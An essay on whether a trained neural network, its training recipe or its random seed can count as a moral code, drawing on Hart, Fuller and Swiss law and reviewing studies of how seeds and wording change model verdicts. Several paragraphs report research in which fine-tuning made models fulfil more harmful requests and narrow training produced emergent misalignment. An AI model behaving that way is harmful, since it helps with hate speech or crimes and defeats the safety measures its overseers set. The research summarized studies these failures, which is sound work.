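In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park (summarized in Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not be. Fuller denied that the wording of a rule could settle any case by itself. His counterexample was a military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it would be odd to conclude that the rule forbids the memorial.

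Hart develops his side in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argues that careful drafting can't remove the uncertainty, which he calls open texture. Drafters can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in all of them. People who ban cars to keep a park quiet have decided that quiet matters more than driving. If nobody thought of electric toy cars, they haven't decided whether quiet also matters more than a child's pleasure in driving one. Hart adds that drafters could provide for everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every way these could combine.

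The example with promises and harm describes such a world. It has only four kinds of case, so a team could write a complete code for it in four lines. There is no complete list of the kinds of case that arise in the real world, so a statute or a dataset will always leave some cases open.

Hart also compares teaching by rule with teaching by example. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The boy has to guess whether he must use the same hand, or put the hat under the seat. A spoken rule, that men must take off their hats in church, is much clearer. But in a doubtful case even a spoken rule only provides a clear example to compare with the new case, so Hart thinks the difference between the two methods is smaller than it looks. English judges have derived many rules from earlier cases, and a great number are as definite as any statute. So consisting of examples does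 not by itself make a dataset of judged cases too vague to be a code. Judges do have an advantage, though, because earlier judges explained their decisions, while training labels usually come without explanations.

A code also doesn't have to list all its exceptions. Suppose someone promises to visit a friend and then finds that going would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. She may break the promise, and nobody could list every other emergency that would excuse her. Hart thinks there is still a rule about keeping promises, because a rule that ends with "unless" is still a rule. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, develops a logical framework in which legal rules can bind people even when their exceptions can't all be listed. If Hart and Holton are right, McDowell's observation that exceptions never run out counts only against codes that people apply mechanically.

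### A judge and a seed

The Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, has an explicit procedure for cases it doesn't cover. *Some Observations on the Role of the Judge* (von Overbeck, 1977) explains that the code's makers deliberately rejected the idea of a complete code. The makers of the earlier German code wrote 2,385 articles and tried to leave as few gaps as possible, while the Swiss often wrote only guidelines and left the rest to judges. Under Article 1 of the Swiss code, a court that finds no provision for a case follows customary law. If there is none, it decides by "the rule that it would make as legislator" (English translation hosted by WIPO), and in doing so must follow established doctrine and case law.

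Adding a seed to a recipe also completes an incomplete code, but it works very differently from a Swiss judge's method. The judge has to find a rule that will suit later cases as well as the one before her, and that fits existing law. She looks for similar situations that the Code does cover, weighs the interests of everyone involved, and explains why she prefers one scholar's opinion to another's.

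In a case from the 1960s, building work made a tea room and bakery hard to reach for two years. Under the Code, a nuisance had to stop if it was excessive and could otherwise continue. This one was clearly excessive, but nobody could have put up the building without it. The Swiss Federal Court decided that modern building methods had revealed a gap in the Code, and ruled that the work could continue if the builder paid damages. A classifier that can return only "stop" or "continue" could not have produced this ruling with any random seed.

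Judges can also correct one another, and their rulings give later courts and Parliament arguments to accept or reject. The Code originally allowed only the husband to challenge the presumption that he was the father of his wife's child. The Federal Court long held that this restriction was deliberate and applied even when the mother had since married the real father. Several lower courts disagreed, and the Federal Court eventually allowed the child to challenge the presumption too, under certain conditions. It reasoned that the child's interest in belonging to its real family deserved as much protection as the husband's interest. Parliament later wrote a broader version of the child's right into the Code.

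A random seed fills gaps in a code before anyone has noticed them. Hart criticizes lawyers who fix the meaning of a rule rigidly and so settle future issues "in advance, but also in the dark". The phrase fits seeds even better, because people can at least apply a rigid rule themselves and predict the result, which they can't do with a seed.

This comparison shows judges at their best. The Swiss scholar Arthur Meier-Hayoz found that they are reluctant to act as legislators and prefer to present a new rule as an interpretation of the old law, hiding the policy considerations that decided the case. He accused the Federal Court of doing this in 1968, when it made some divorces between foreigners easier but described the change as a stricter reading of the statute. If judges don't give their real reasons, they may seem less different from a seed.

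Hart has a good answer to the related worry that many judges decide by hunch. A chess player often moves a piece without thinking about the rules, but she is still following them, because she would cite them if someone challenged her move and would object if her opponent broke them. A baby who happens to push a piece to the right square isn't following any rule. Whether a decision is accountable depends mostly on what the judge is prepared to defend afterwards. Meier-Hayoz could criticize the divorce decision because the court had published a justification.

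Completeness is a poor test of whether something is a code, because Swiss law would fail it and a program that returned "permitted" for every case would pass. The recipe can leave cases open and still be a code, as long as people have an acceptable way to deal with those cases.

### Making general principles more specific

Doctors and philosophers have tried to fill gaps in a moral code without a court. The best-known principles in medical ethics are Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) traces such lists to the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose basic duties can each give way when they conflict with another. When the patient forbids her doctor to tell her sisters about a dangerous gene, respect for her autonomy conflicts with doing good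 to her sisters.

One response is to rank the principles. The philosopher Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above doing good, which would require keeping the secret however great the danger to the sisters. Another is to weigh them in each case, but Henry Richardson objected that weighing by intuition is arbitrary. Beauchamp and Childress relied on weighing in their early editions, but later turned to specification, adding detail to a principle until it gives clearer guidance. For example, "respect patients' secrets" might become "respect patients' secrets unless a relative faces a grave danger that a warning could prevent". They still weigh principles when a conflict remains.

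Specification also has a limit. If the uncodifiability thesis is true, as Furlan argues against its critics, nobody can finish the list of exceptions. For example, the added clause about relatives doesn't cover a relative who has said she never wants to know. But a hospital can add that exception when the case comes up and discuss whether it is justified, so an unfinished specification is still useful.

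Richardson's complaint applies more strongly to a trained classifier, even though the network returns a verdict for every combination of considerations. A doctor who weighs autonomy against the sisters' health by intuition can at least describe what moved her, but if the network's verdict depends on the seed, no one weighed the two.

### Rules that people can find and follow

Fuller is the usual authority on what makes rules usable. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each dispute separately and so makes no general rules. He keeps his rules secret. He makes rules that apply to the past, rules that nobody can understand, rules that contradict each other and rules that nobody could obey. He changes his rules so often that his subjects can't keep up, and he ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller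 thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of these ways would have made no law at all, rather than bad law.

A person's private moral code may not have to meet these requirements. But a hospital that expects its doctors to follow a classifier is in a position more like Rex's, and it risks several of the same failures.

Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but not make the code intelligible. Publishing the recipe helps more if it contains a written statement of values. A dataset is harder to use. Reading Delphi's 1.75 million judgments at ten seconds each would take about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The training program is shorter but less informative. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the source code of a machine-learning system shows only the learning method, not the rule the system learned.

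Retraining can make a code less constant. If the hospital trains a new network every month with a new seed, the verdict on a patient's secret may change from month to month even though nobody has edited the recipe. Keeping the same seed wouldn't prevent this if the team also adds data, because any change can alter the course of training. Rex's last failure, ignoring his own rules, is a danger only if the recipe is the code, because a network that is the code can't violate it.

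Real legal codes fall short of Fuller's ideal too. The Swiss Code was written for ordinary people to understand, but von Overbeck doubts that a person without legal training would understand much of it. She would probably read a rule in isolation, without knowing which general rules also apply, and she couldn't easily research the court decisions that interpret it. But she can ask a lawyer, who can usually explain what the law requires and why. No comparable profession can yet do this reliably for large networks.

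### Standards and guides

Some moral principles aren't meant to guide anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people use to decide what to do. In its stock market example, "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success but is useless to someone choosing shares today, while "Have a diversified portfolio" is much more helpful. Many utilitarians treat their principle of maximizing happiness as a standard and recommend common rules, such as keeping promises, as guides. Kant seems to have wanted one principle to be both. A guide may leave room for judgment, so it doesn't have to be a procedure a computer could carry out.

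Under this distinction, an unreadable network could still be a standard, even if nobody could use it as a guide. If its weights captured exactly what makes acts wrong, their being unreadable would be no objection, just as the principle of utility isn't false because people find it hard to apply. But anyone can understand what the principle of utility claims and argue about whether it's true. With an unreadable network, people could check only the verdicts. Matching verdicts reveal little about what makes an act wrong, as the promise function and the harm function show, so nobody could tell that the network was a standard.

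The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have described a way to make such a system usable. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict that lawmakers will set general goals and machines will translate them into "microdirectives", simple commands for particular situations. A speed limit is clear but ignores the weather, while "drive carefully" covers all conditions but leaves drivers unsure what it requires. A machine could calculate a safe speed for this driver on this road in this rain and display it on the dashboard. The driver wouldn't need to understand the calculation. Traffic lights already work a little like this, since drivers obey them without knowing how the city times them.

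On this view, a doctor can use the classifier without reading its weights. She describes her patient's case and gets the answer "tell the family", which is as clear as any rule. A trained model can therefore guide people one case at a time.

This kind of guidance doesn't help much with planning, because a doctor who wants to know whether she can promise secrecy has to consider cases that haven't happened yet. She could submit imaginary ones, but she would have to guess which details matter. A more basic difficulty is that a classifier trained on verdicts has only the goal of matching them. The networks that return "tell the family" and those that return "keep the secret" match them equally well, so this goal can't settle which directive the doctor ought to receive. Casey and Niblett's machine, by contrast, has a goal that lawmakers chose, such as fewer accidents without long delays, and engineers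 can compare its directives with the accident figures.

In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver raises a further objection, that turning laws into computer code can remove the room people need to interpret legal rules, discuss them and challenge them in particular circumstances. Somebody has to interpret a rule written in ordinary language before acting on it, but a program can carry out a decision without that step. This worry is smaller when a classifier only advises a doctor, who can still disagree. But Diver mentions benefit calculators whose results people treat as legally correct even when they aren't, and busy doctors may treat a classifier's advice the same way.

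### Committing to a recipe and a seed

Finally, someone must be able to answer for a code's verdicts. Chance makes this difficult, because any result that a random process could have produced looks consistent with the rules. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that he cheated. With a computer, he can also run the draw thousands of times and report the result he likes.

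Kroll and colleagues use the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year, to show how a process can use chance and still be accountable. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and in one year programming errors led it to announce incorrect results. Publishing the software would not settle these doubts. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners, and applicants don't want the government to publish their names.

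Their solution relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Let *F* be a file and *k* a long random number that serves as a key. The agency publishes

*C* = H(*k*, *F*),

where H is a standard function that turns any file into a short string. Nobody can work out the file from *C*, and the agency can't find a different file and key that produce the same string. When it later reveals *k* and *F*, anyone can compute *C* again and confirm that the file is the one it sealed. An agency that refuses to open its commitment has obviously misbehaved, and a court could assume the worst about the contents.

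The agency also needs a seed that it can't control. It could throw dice in public or use random numbers that an outside body publishes. Physical methods can fail even without fraud. The 1969 draft lottery selected American men for military service by birthday, and those born in some months were more likely to be called than others. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources of randomness.

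A hospital could apply the method to its moral classifier as follows.

1. The team finishes the recipe, including the dataset, the program, the test a network must pass and the conditions for abandoning a run. It publishes a commitment to all of this, and another to a secret number *t*.
2. A public lottery later produces a number *L*. The team computes the seed as H(*L*, *t*, *n*), where *n* is a fixed number that identifies the project. The team chose *t* before it knew *L*, and the people who run the lottery don't know *t*, so neither can steer the seed alone.
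3. The team trains the network on software that gives the same result on every run, and publishes a commitment to the finished weights.
4. An auditor opens the commitments, computes the seed and repeats the training, or enough of it to be confident that the weights match.
5. For each patient, the hospital records commitments to the case and the verdict. It can then show that the same network judged every case.

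Some of these checks could keep the patients' cases private. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can show an outsider that a committed rule, applied to a committed case, gives a committed result, without revealing any of the three. Where such proofs take too much computation, the hospital could let a trusted auditor see the data instead.

A team could cheat this procedure by committing to 1,000 slightly different recipes, training them all and revealing only the one whose network it likes. To prevent this, it should publicly register a single recipe. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which an official who knows the coming random numbers reorders the cases so that the people he favours get the best numbers. They suggest that he may have to commit to the order in advance.

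### What the check proves

If everything matches, the team followed the recipe it announced, didn't choose the seed based on the results it gave, and used the same network for every patient. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, which means that officials announce a set of rules and apply them consistently.

Passing the five steps doesn't prove that the doctors were right to reveal their patient's secret. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that showing that a procedure is well justified is a separate task, and that a program can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy. A recipe full of prejudiced judgments would pass all five steps. The complete record of the patient's case would end with a lottery number, whereas the tea room's owner received an argument about why the building work could continue.

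The method can cover some matters of substance if people first say what they want. Kroll and colleagues note that designers never fix a learned decision rule directly, so policymakers have to name properties that the system should have. The hospital could require that a verdict stay the same when only the patient's sex changes, and its software could check this by running each case twice. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools can't guarantee an absence of bias, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, the network might pass the test about sex and still give worse verdicts to patients from poor districts if the people who judged the training cases did.

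Accountability also requires a standard for judging verdicts. Hart illustrates this with a game that acquires an official scorer. The scorer's decisions are final, but he still has to apply the scoring rule and can make mistakes. If the only rule were that the score is whatever he decides, he couldn't be wrong, and the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Treating the trained model as the code likewise leaves no standard by which its verdicts could be wrong. A hospital that wants quick, consistent decisions can instead make the network's verdicts final for daily work and keep its written principles as the code. A doctor can then still show that a verdict was mistaken and ask the hospital to change the network.

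The table includes Swiss law, with its judges, as a comparison. None of the four candidates from training meets every demand, so anyone who requires a code to meet them all will conclude that none of the four is a code.

| Candidate | Settles every case | Usable as a guide | Open to checking | Gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | No, only where acceptable runs agree | Yes for written values, barely for a large dataset | Yes, and people can judge networks against it | Only those that people wrote into it |
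| Recipe with seed | Yes, if training repeats exactly | Not before training | Yes, with advance commitments | None for verdicts that depend on the seed |
| Trained model | Yes, for any input | Yes, one case at a time | Only that everyone got the same model | None from a simple classifier; a language model's may not be the real ones |
| Distribution over verdicts | Only where the probability is 0 or 1 | Only with a further rule for using the probabilities | Yes, by training more networks | None |
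| Swiss Civil Code with judges | Yes, once a judge has ruled | Yes, often with a lawyer's help | Yes, through appeals and published decisions | Yes, though not always the real ones |

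## How far the seed changes moral verdicts

The more often networks trained from different seeds disagree in their moral verdicts, the more it matters whether a hospital treats the recipe or the trained model as its moral code. If they disagreed often, the hospital's choice of network would determine whether some families hear about a dangerous gene. Researchers have measured how seeds affect many kinds of system, but rarely on moral questions, so most of the evidence concerns behaviour that only resembles a moral verdict.

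### Image networks and maze agents

The best-known early measurements come from the 2020 paper in which D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on images corrupted by, for example, blurring. If the corruption had only made the task harder, all 50 should have lost about the same accuracy. The researchers also found that seeds and similarly arbitrary choices changed how models behaved in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

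Stress tests probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. In one kind, a researcher changes a single detail of a case and checks whether the output changes as it should. For a moral classifier, the researcher could take a case in which a broken promise hurt someone and remove the harm.

A later experiment used a maze game structured much like the dataset about promises and harm. An agent learned to reach a yellow line, so colour and shape both identified the goal. After training, the researchers removed the yellow line and let the agent choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They trained more than 1,000 agents and watched them play over 10 million games.

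In one group of 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, most went to the yellow gem when the alternative was a red line, which suggested that they had learned to follow colour. But when the line was green, many of the same agents went to it instead. The agents from seeds 3016 and 3472 made opposite choices, although both navigated the maze well.

The explanation involved the format of the picture, which the agents received as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line using either of those grids. The researchers meant to test colour against shape, but many agents had learned to look for the goal in one particular grid.

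The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each in 11 situations. They found about ten outliers, including one agent that was fully capable but was the only one to prefer a white gem to a yellow line. The experiment shows that a seed can change what a system pursues without making it less skilful, although a preference for gems over lines has no moral content.

### Harmful requests, biases and opinions

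Whether a language model helps with a harmful request is closer to a moral matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) further trained two small models on ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They repeated each run with five seeds. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, including some for hate speech and for help with crimes, and counted how many the models fulfilled.

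The extra training made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme example, after four passes through the same data, a Llama model could fulfill 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

The seed may not account for the whole gap. Fraser and colleagues seem to have sampled responses randomly, at a temperature of 0.7, and they found noticeable variation even across repeated tests of one model. They also measured compliance rather than moral judgment. A model may help with something it would call wrong if asked, or refuse something it would call permissible.

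In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give a higher estimate after hearing a high number. They took two models already pretrained on large collections of text and trained each to follow instructions under three seeds. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test scores did. Some biases were near zero under one seed and much stronger under another, although most kept their direction when the researchers combined the three runs.

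Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the two models' instruction datasets. The resulting models' biases were closer to those of models with the same pretraining than to those of models with the same instruction data. Nobody has established that moral tendencies behave like these biases, but if they do, changing the seed only in the last stage of training will miss much of the possible variation. The researchers did not repeat the pretraining under new seeds, which would have taken far more compute.

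MultiBERTs pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an older and smaller language model, that differed only in their seeds. It then tested how closely each copy's associations between occupations and gender followed a stereotyped pattern. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. Stereotyping is a morally important property of a model, but this test doesn't measure moral verdicts.

The experiment closest to moral opinion in its subject matter is probably by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They trained three language models on mixtures of the two parties' answers, and then computed an agreement score,

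*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' majority answer and *n*₂ the number on which it gives the Republicans'. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each party equally often.

The experiment used three seeds, five sequences of training methods and 11 mixtures of answers. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training sequence. If 100 questions matched one party or the other, that would be a spread of roughly one to eight questions. Under all three seeds, models usually leaned further toward the majority opinion in their training data than the data did.

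The recipe also affected how much the seed mattered. The spread was smallest, between 0.012 and 0.023, when the second of two training stages taught the model to prefer one given answer over another. It rose to 0.064 for two of the three models when that stage was reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's answers are randomly sampled during reinforcement learning, which adds another source of variation.

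Some tendencies seem quite robust to changes in training. A model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on such advice, using several schedules for the size of each training update. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other subjects, and found no strong example. The largest such difference shrank when they asked more questions. But they varied the schedule rather than the seed, and used only one model and one dataset for this test.

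### Conflicting labels for the same case

The results for language models so far are mostly averages over many requests or questions. Someone asking about her own broken promise needs to know how often networks disagree about a single case. Some figures come from research on predictive multiplicity, in which models that are equally accurate overall make conflicting predictions for the same person.

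In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues (2024) studied programs that label online posts as toxic or acceptable. They trained the same language model on the same data 40 times, changing only the seed, and discarded five versions that fell too far short of a leading public model. For 34.2% of the texts, at least two of the remaining 35 versions disagreed on the label. On average, a pair of versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. For a second set of 16 models, trained from a different starting model on a different dataset, the corresponding figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

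The larger figure in each pair grows with the number of models the researchers trained, because each additional model is another chance for a conflict. With only two models, it would be the rate at which those two disagreed. The average disagreement rate across pairs of models doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing experiments.

Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the problem somewhat when they compare the models to a judge who tosses a coin in 34% of cases. They calculate that the models disagree on contested texts as much as they would if 14% gave one label and 86% the other. A closer comparison would be a court on which about five of 35 judges dissent. The texts were also difficult. The leading public model labelled 83% of texts correctly in the dataset it had learned from, but only 58% to 68% in the other three, where guessing would get about half right. More accurate models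 might disagree less.

The models disagreed more often about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some on which all the annotators agreed, so the difficulty of the texts doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Conflicting labels were also more common for texts attacking some groups than others. In the first set of models, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. Calling a text toxic is partly a moral judgment, and only the seed differed between the models, so this experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how seeds affect moral verdicts.

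Predictions about released prisoners show a similar amount of disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, worked with records from Catalan prisons and collected 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. When they applied these rules to 1,881 people released in 2019, two rules picked at random gave the same prediction about whether a person would return to prison in 91% of cases. But for roughly 30% of the people, at least two of the 78 rules gave different predictions.

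These rules differed in more than their seeds, because the search was designed to collect alternatives. They also predict an event rather than judge right or wrong, although prison staff use such predictions in decisions that affect parole. The case is still useful because Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant", whereas Singh and Castillo, with nearly the same numbers, describe the disagreement as limited.

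In the worst case, where a large number of models are each wrong about 30% of people and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, two models will disagree on 42% of people (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The Catalan rules disagreed far less than this because they tended to make the same mistakes. Most of their disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the rules produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. A moral classifier would do the equivalent by labelling an act wrong only if every network labels it wrong. This removes chance from the decision once the team has chosen its networks, but it means that a single unusual network can clear an act that all the others label wrong.

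### How a stable average hides changed verdicts

The best case that seed variation is mostly harmless comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained a standard image classifier 60,000 times under different seeds. The networks were 94.42% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Some were more than 95% accurate, so Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to see whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter were better than average there by only 0.02 percentage points.

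Those differences in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from which images happened to be in the test. On enough similar images, nearly all the networks would be equally accurate. A team that cared only about the total number of mistakes could train one network without worrying about its seed.

The networks disagreed more on individual images, with 36.2% labeling one image correctly and 60.7% labeling another correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have labeled both correctly, and 21.83% did. Jordan found this near-independence across almost the whole test. The errors behave like thousands of separate biased coin tosses, so the variation largely cancels out in the total.

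The stable total conceals changes on individual images, and their number can be estimated. Suppose a fraction ε of networks get a certain image wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of a network's number of mistakes is the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all the images. Jordan used this formula to predict a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, or 14.5 images, so the sum is 14.5² ≈ 210. The chance that exactly one of two networks gets a given image wrong is 2ε(1 − ε), which is twice the term in that sum. Exactly one of the two is therefore wrong on about 420 images, although their numbers of correct answers typically differ by only around 20.

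The averages for language models can hide changes in the same way. A model that fulfils 73% of harmful requests and one that fulfils 82% must differ on at least 9% of the requests, and could differ on as many as 45% if they never refuse the same one. The agreement score of Liu and colleagues can hide even more. One model could side with Democrats on the first half of the questions and Republicans on the second, while another does the reverse. Both would score 0.5 despite disagreeing on every question.

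Jordan's reassuring result also has limits, two of which Jordan points out. Networks differed in real quality when their training was unstable, and also when the test cases came from a different source than the training cases. The second exception matters for moral classifiers, because people are likely to consult them about situations that the dataset didn't cover. And calling the variation harmless because the number of errors stays the same requires an answer key. In a contested moral case there may be no agreed answer, and even where there is one, a person whom a network wrongly condemns gains nothing from its being right about somebody else. (Whether an arbitrary verdict wrongs her is a separate question.)

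Later researchers have measured differences that total accuracy leaves out. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) proposes comparing networks by their scores before these become yes-or-no answers. Two networks might both classify a harmless broken promise as wrong, one with a score of 0.1 and the other with a score of 5. A small change in the case could reverse the first verdict but would probably not change the second. The work on content moderation counts conflicting verdicts on individual texts. Neither approach contradicts Jordan's finding about average accuracy.

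### Rewording a dilemma

A verdict that changes with the seed is less remarkable if small changes in the question also change it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four language models, all released by spring 2025, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers then had another model rewrite the stories without changing the underlying conflict.

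Minor edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency, since asking the same question three times produced at least one different answer in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the point of view, such as telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3% of the verdicts.

The instructions mattered about as much. When the researchers asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts on the original stories changed. When they let the models respond freely and then inferred the verdict from the response, 55% changed. Some of that 55% may come from errors in classifying the free responses, which human readers also found hard to classify.

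In one story, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which often made her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

Across all the rewritten versions, verdicts that blamed no one changed most often, at 54%, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. In 58% of the changes, the narrator went from blameless to at fault or the other way round.

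An earlier comparison, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), reports that models from several companies had very similar overall moral profiles, usually putting care and fairness ahead of loyalty and sanctity. But when the researchers posed the same dilemma as a single statement to agree with and then as a choice among several options, some models were much less consistent than others.

Liu and colleagues varied both the seed and the wording in one project. Across three seeds, the general relationship between a model's training data and its opinions stayed the same. Listing the answer options in reverse order usually flipped that relationship, apparently because the models had learned to prefer certain option numbers. Reversing the options also affected ordinary instruction-tuned models, which had not received this opinion training. Their answers differed from those under the other formats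 on about half of the questions.

On this evidence, the wording of a question can easily matter more than the seed. But a user with only one network can see the effect of wording by rephrasing the question, whereas she can't test the effect of the seed.

### Asking people the same question again

People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the cases appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order.

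In two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a case. In individual contested cases, they departed from it about 10% to 14% of the time, though Boerstler and colleagues summarize the rate as around 10% to 18%. The two analyses included only 19 and 52 people. But they also mention an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

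These figures must be converted before they can be compared with disagreement between networks. If someone chooses one patient 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. The average rate of conflict is lower because some participants always gave the same answer and others answered almost at random, so roughly a fifth of the pairs of answers to a contested case in the larger experiment would conflict.

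| What changed | Who or what judged | Cases | How often verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Content-moderation models of Gomez and colleagues | Online texts, easy and hard | 7–8% of pairs |
| Nothing, asked three times | Language models tested by van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Personal conflicts | 4–13% had at least one different answer |
| Minor details | The same models | The same conflicts | 7.5% |
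| Point of view | The same models | The same conflicts | 24.3% |
| The day and the order of presentation | Participants of Boerstler and colleagues | Contested kidney cases | About 20% of pairs |
| The day and the order of presentation | The same participants | Uncontested kidney cases | Under 2% of pairs |

The table can't establish that changing the seed affects verdicts less than asking the same person again on another day, because the rows come from different tasks and the language models chose among five verdicts while the others chose between two. People were inconsistent almost entirely about cases on which they also disagreed with one another, while the content-moderation models sometimes disagreed where human annotators were unanimous. A team can more easily accept the first kind of inconsistency, because reasonable people support either answer.

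Participants also answered less consistently when the two patients had nearly equal priority by the participant's own standards, and they took longer over answers that broke their usual pattern. The Catalan prison data showed a similar pattern for scores close to the cutoff. In the Reddit experiment, rewording a story was more likely to change a model's verdict if the model already gave varying answers to the same text. Close calls seem to be less stable for both people and models, though seeds can evidently change the verdict in some easy cases too.

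Human inconsistency can enter a classifier through its dataset. Boerstler and colleagues trained simple models on the answers from single sessions of about 60 cases, then compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, models of one type trained on different sessions with the same person agreed on an average of 79.6% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the person with a fixed rule applied without error, agreement rose only to 88.6%. The models still disagreed on more than a tenth of pairs because each had learned from a different small sample.

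### The missing experiment

None of these experiments retrains a large language model under many seeds and then compares its verdicts on individual moral cases. A limited search of papers posted since 2025 found no study that does, though one may exist. Comparing released models can't isolate the seed's effect, because models from different companies also differ in their data, design and written values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models relied on different moral considerations when judging dilemmas, but could not determine which part of training caused this.

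The experiment would start with one recipe and enough runs to reveal minority verdicts. If 10% of seeds lead to an unusual verdict on some case, three runs have a 27% chance of including one, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Thirty runs would therefore be a reasonable minimum, although they would estimate proportions only roughly. If 21 of the 30 networks condemned a harmless broken promise, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Finding an outlier as rare as the strangest maze agent with the same 95% confidence would take about 1,500 runs.

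The cases should include several hundred that people agree about and several hundred that divide them. The researchers could use Boerstler and colleagues' thresholds of more than 90% agreement for the first group and less than 75% for the second. The people who sort the cases should answer them again a week or two later, so that the researchers can compare networks with people on the same questions. Some cases should separate features that usually occur together in the training data, such as a broken promise that harms no one.

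The researchers would then need to keep other sources of variation out of the result. They could set the temperature to zero, use software that returns identical answers to identical requests, and word each case the same way for every network. They could then run a second round with several wordings of each case, to see whether the verdicts that change with the wording are the same ones that change with the seed. If so, a team could find many of its seed-dependent verdicts by rewording questions to a single network, without training more networks.

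For each case, the main result would be the number of networks that condemn the act. If *m* out of *K* networks do, the proportion of pairs that disagree is

2*m*(*K* − *m*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)).

If 21 of 30 training runs give one verdict and 9 give the other, two runs picked at random will disagree about 43% of the time. The researchers should publish this figure for every case, with separate averages for contested and uncontested cases. A single average could look reassuring just because most of the cases were easy.

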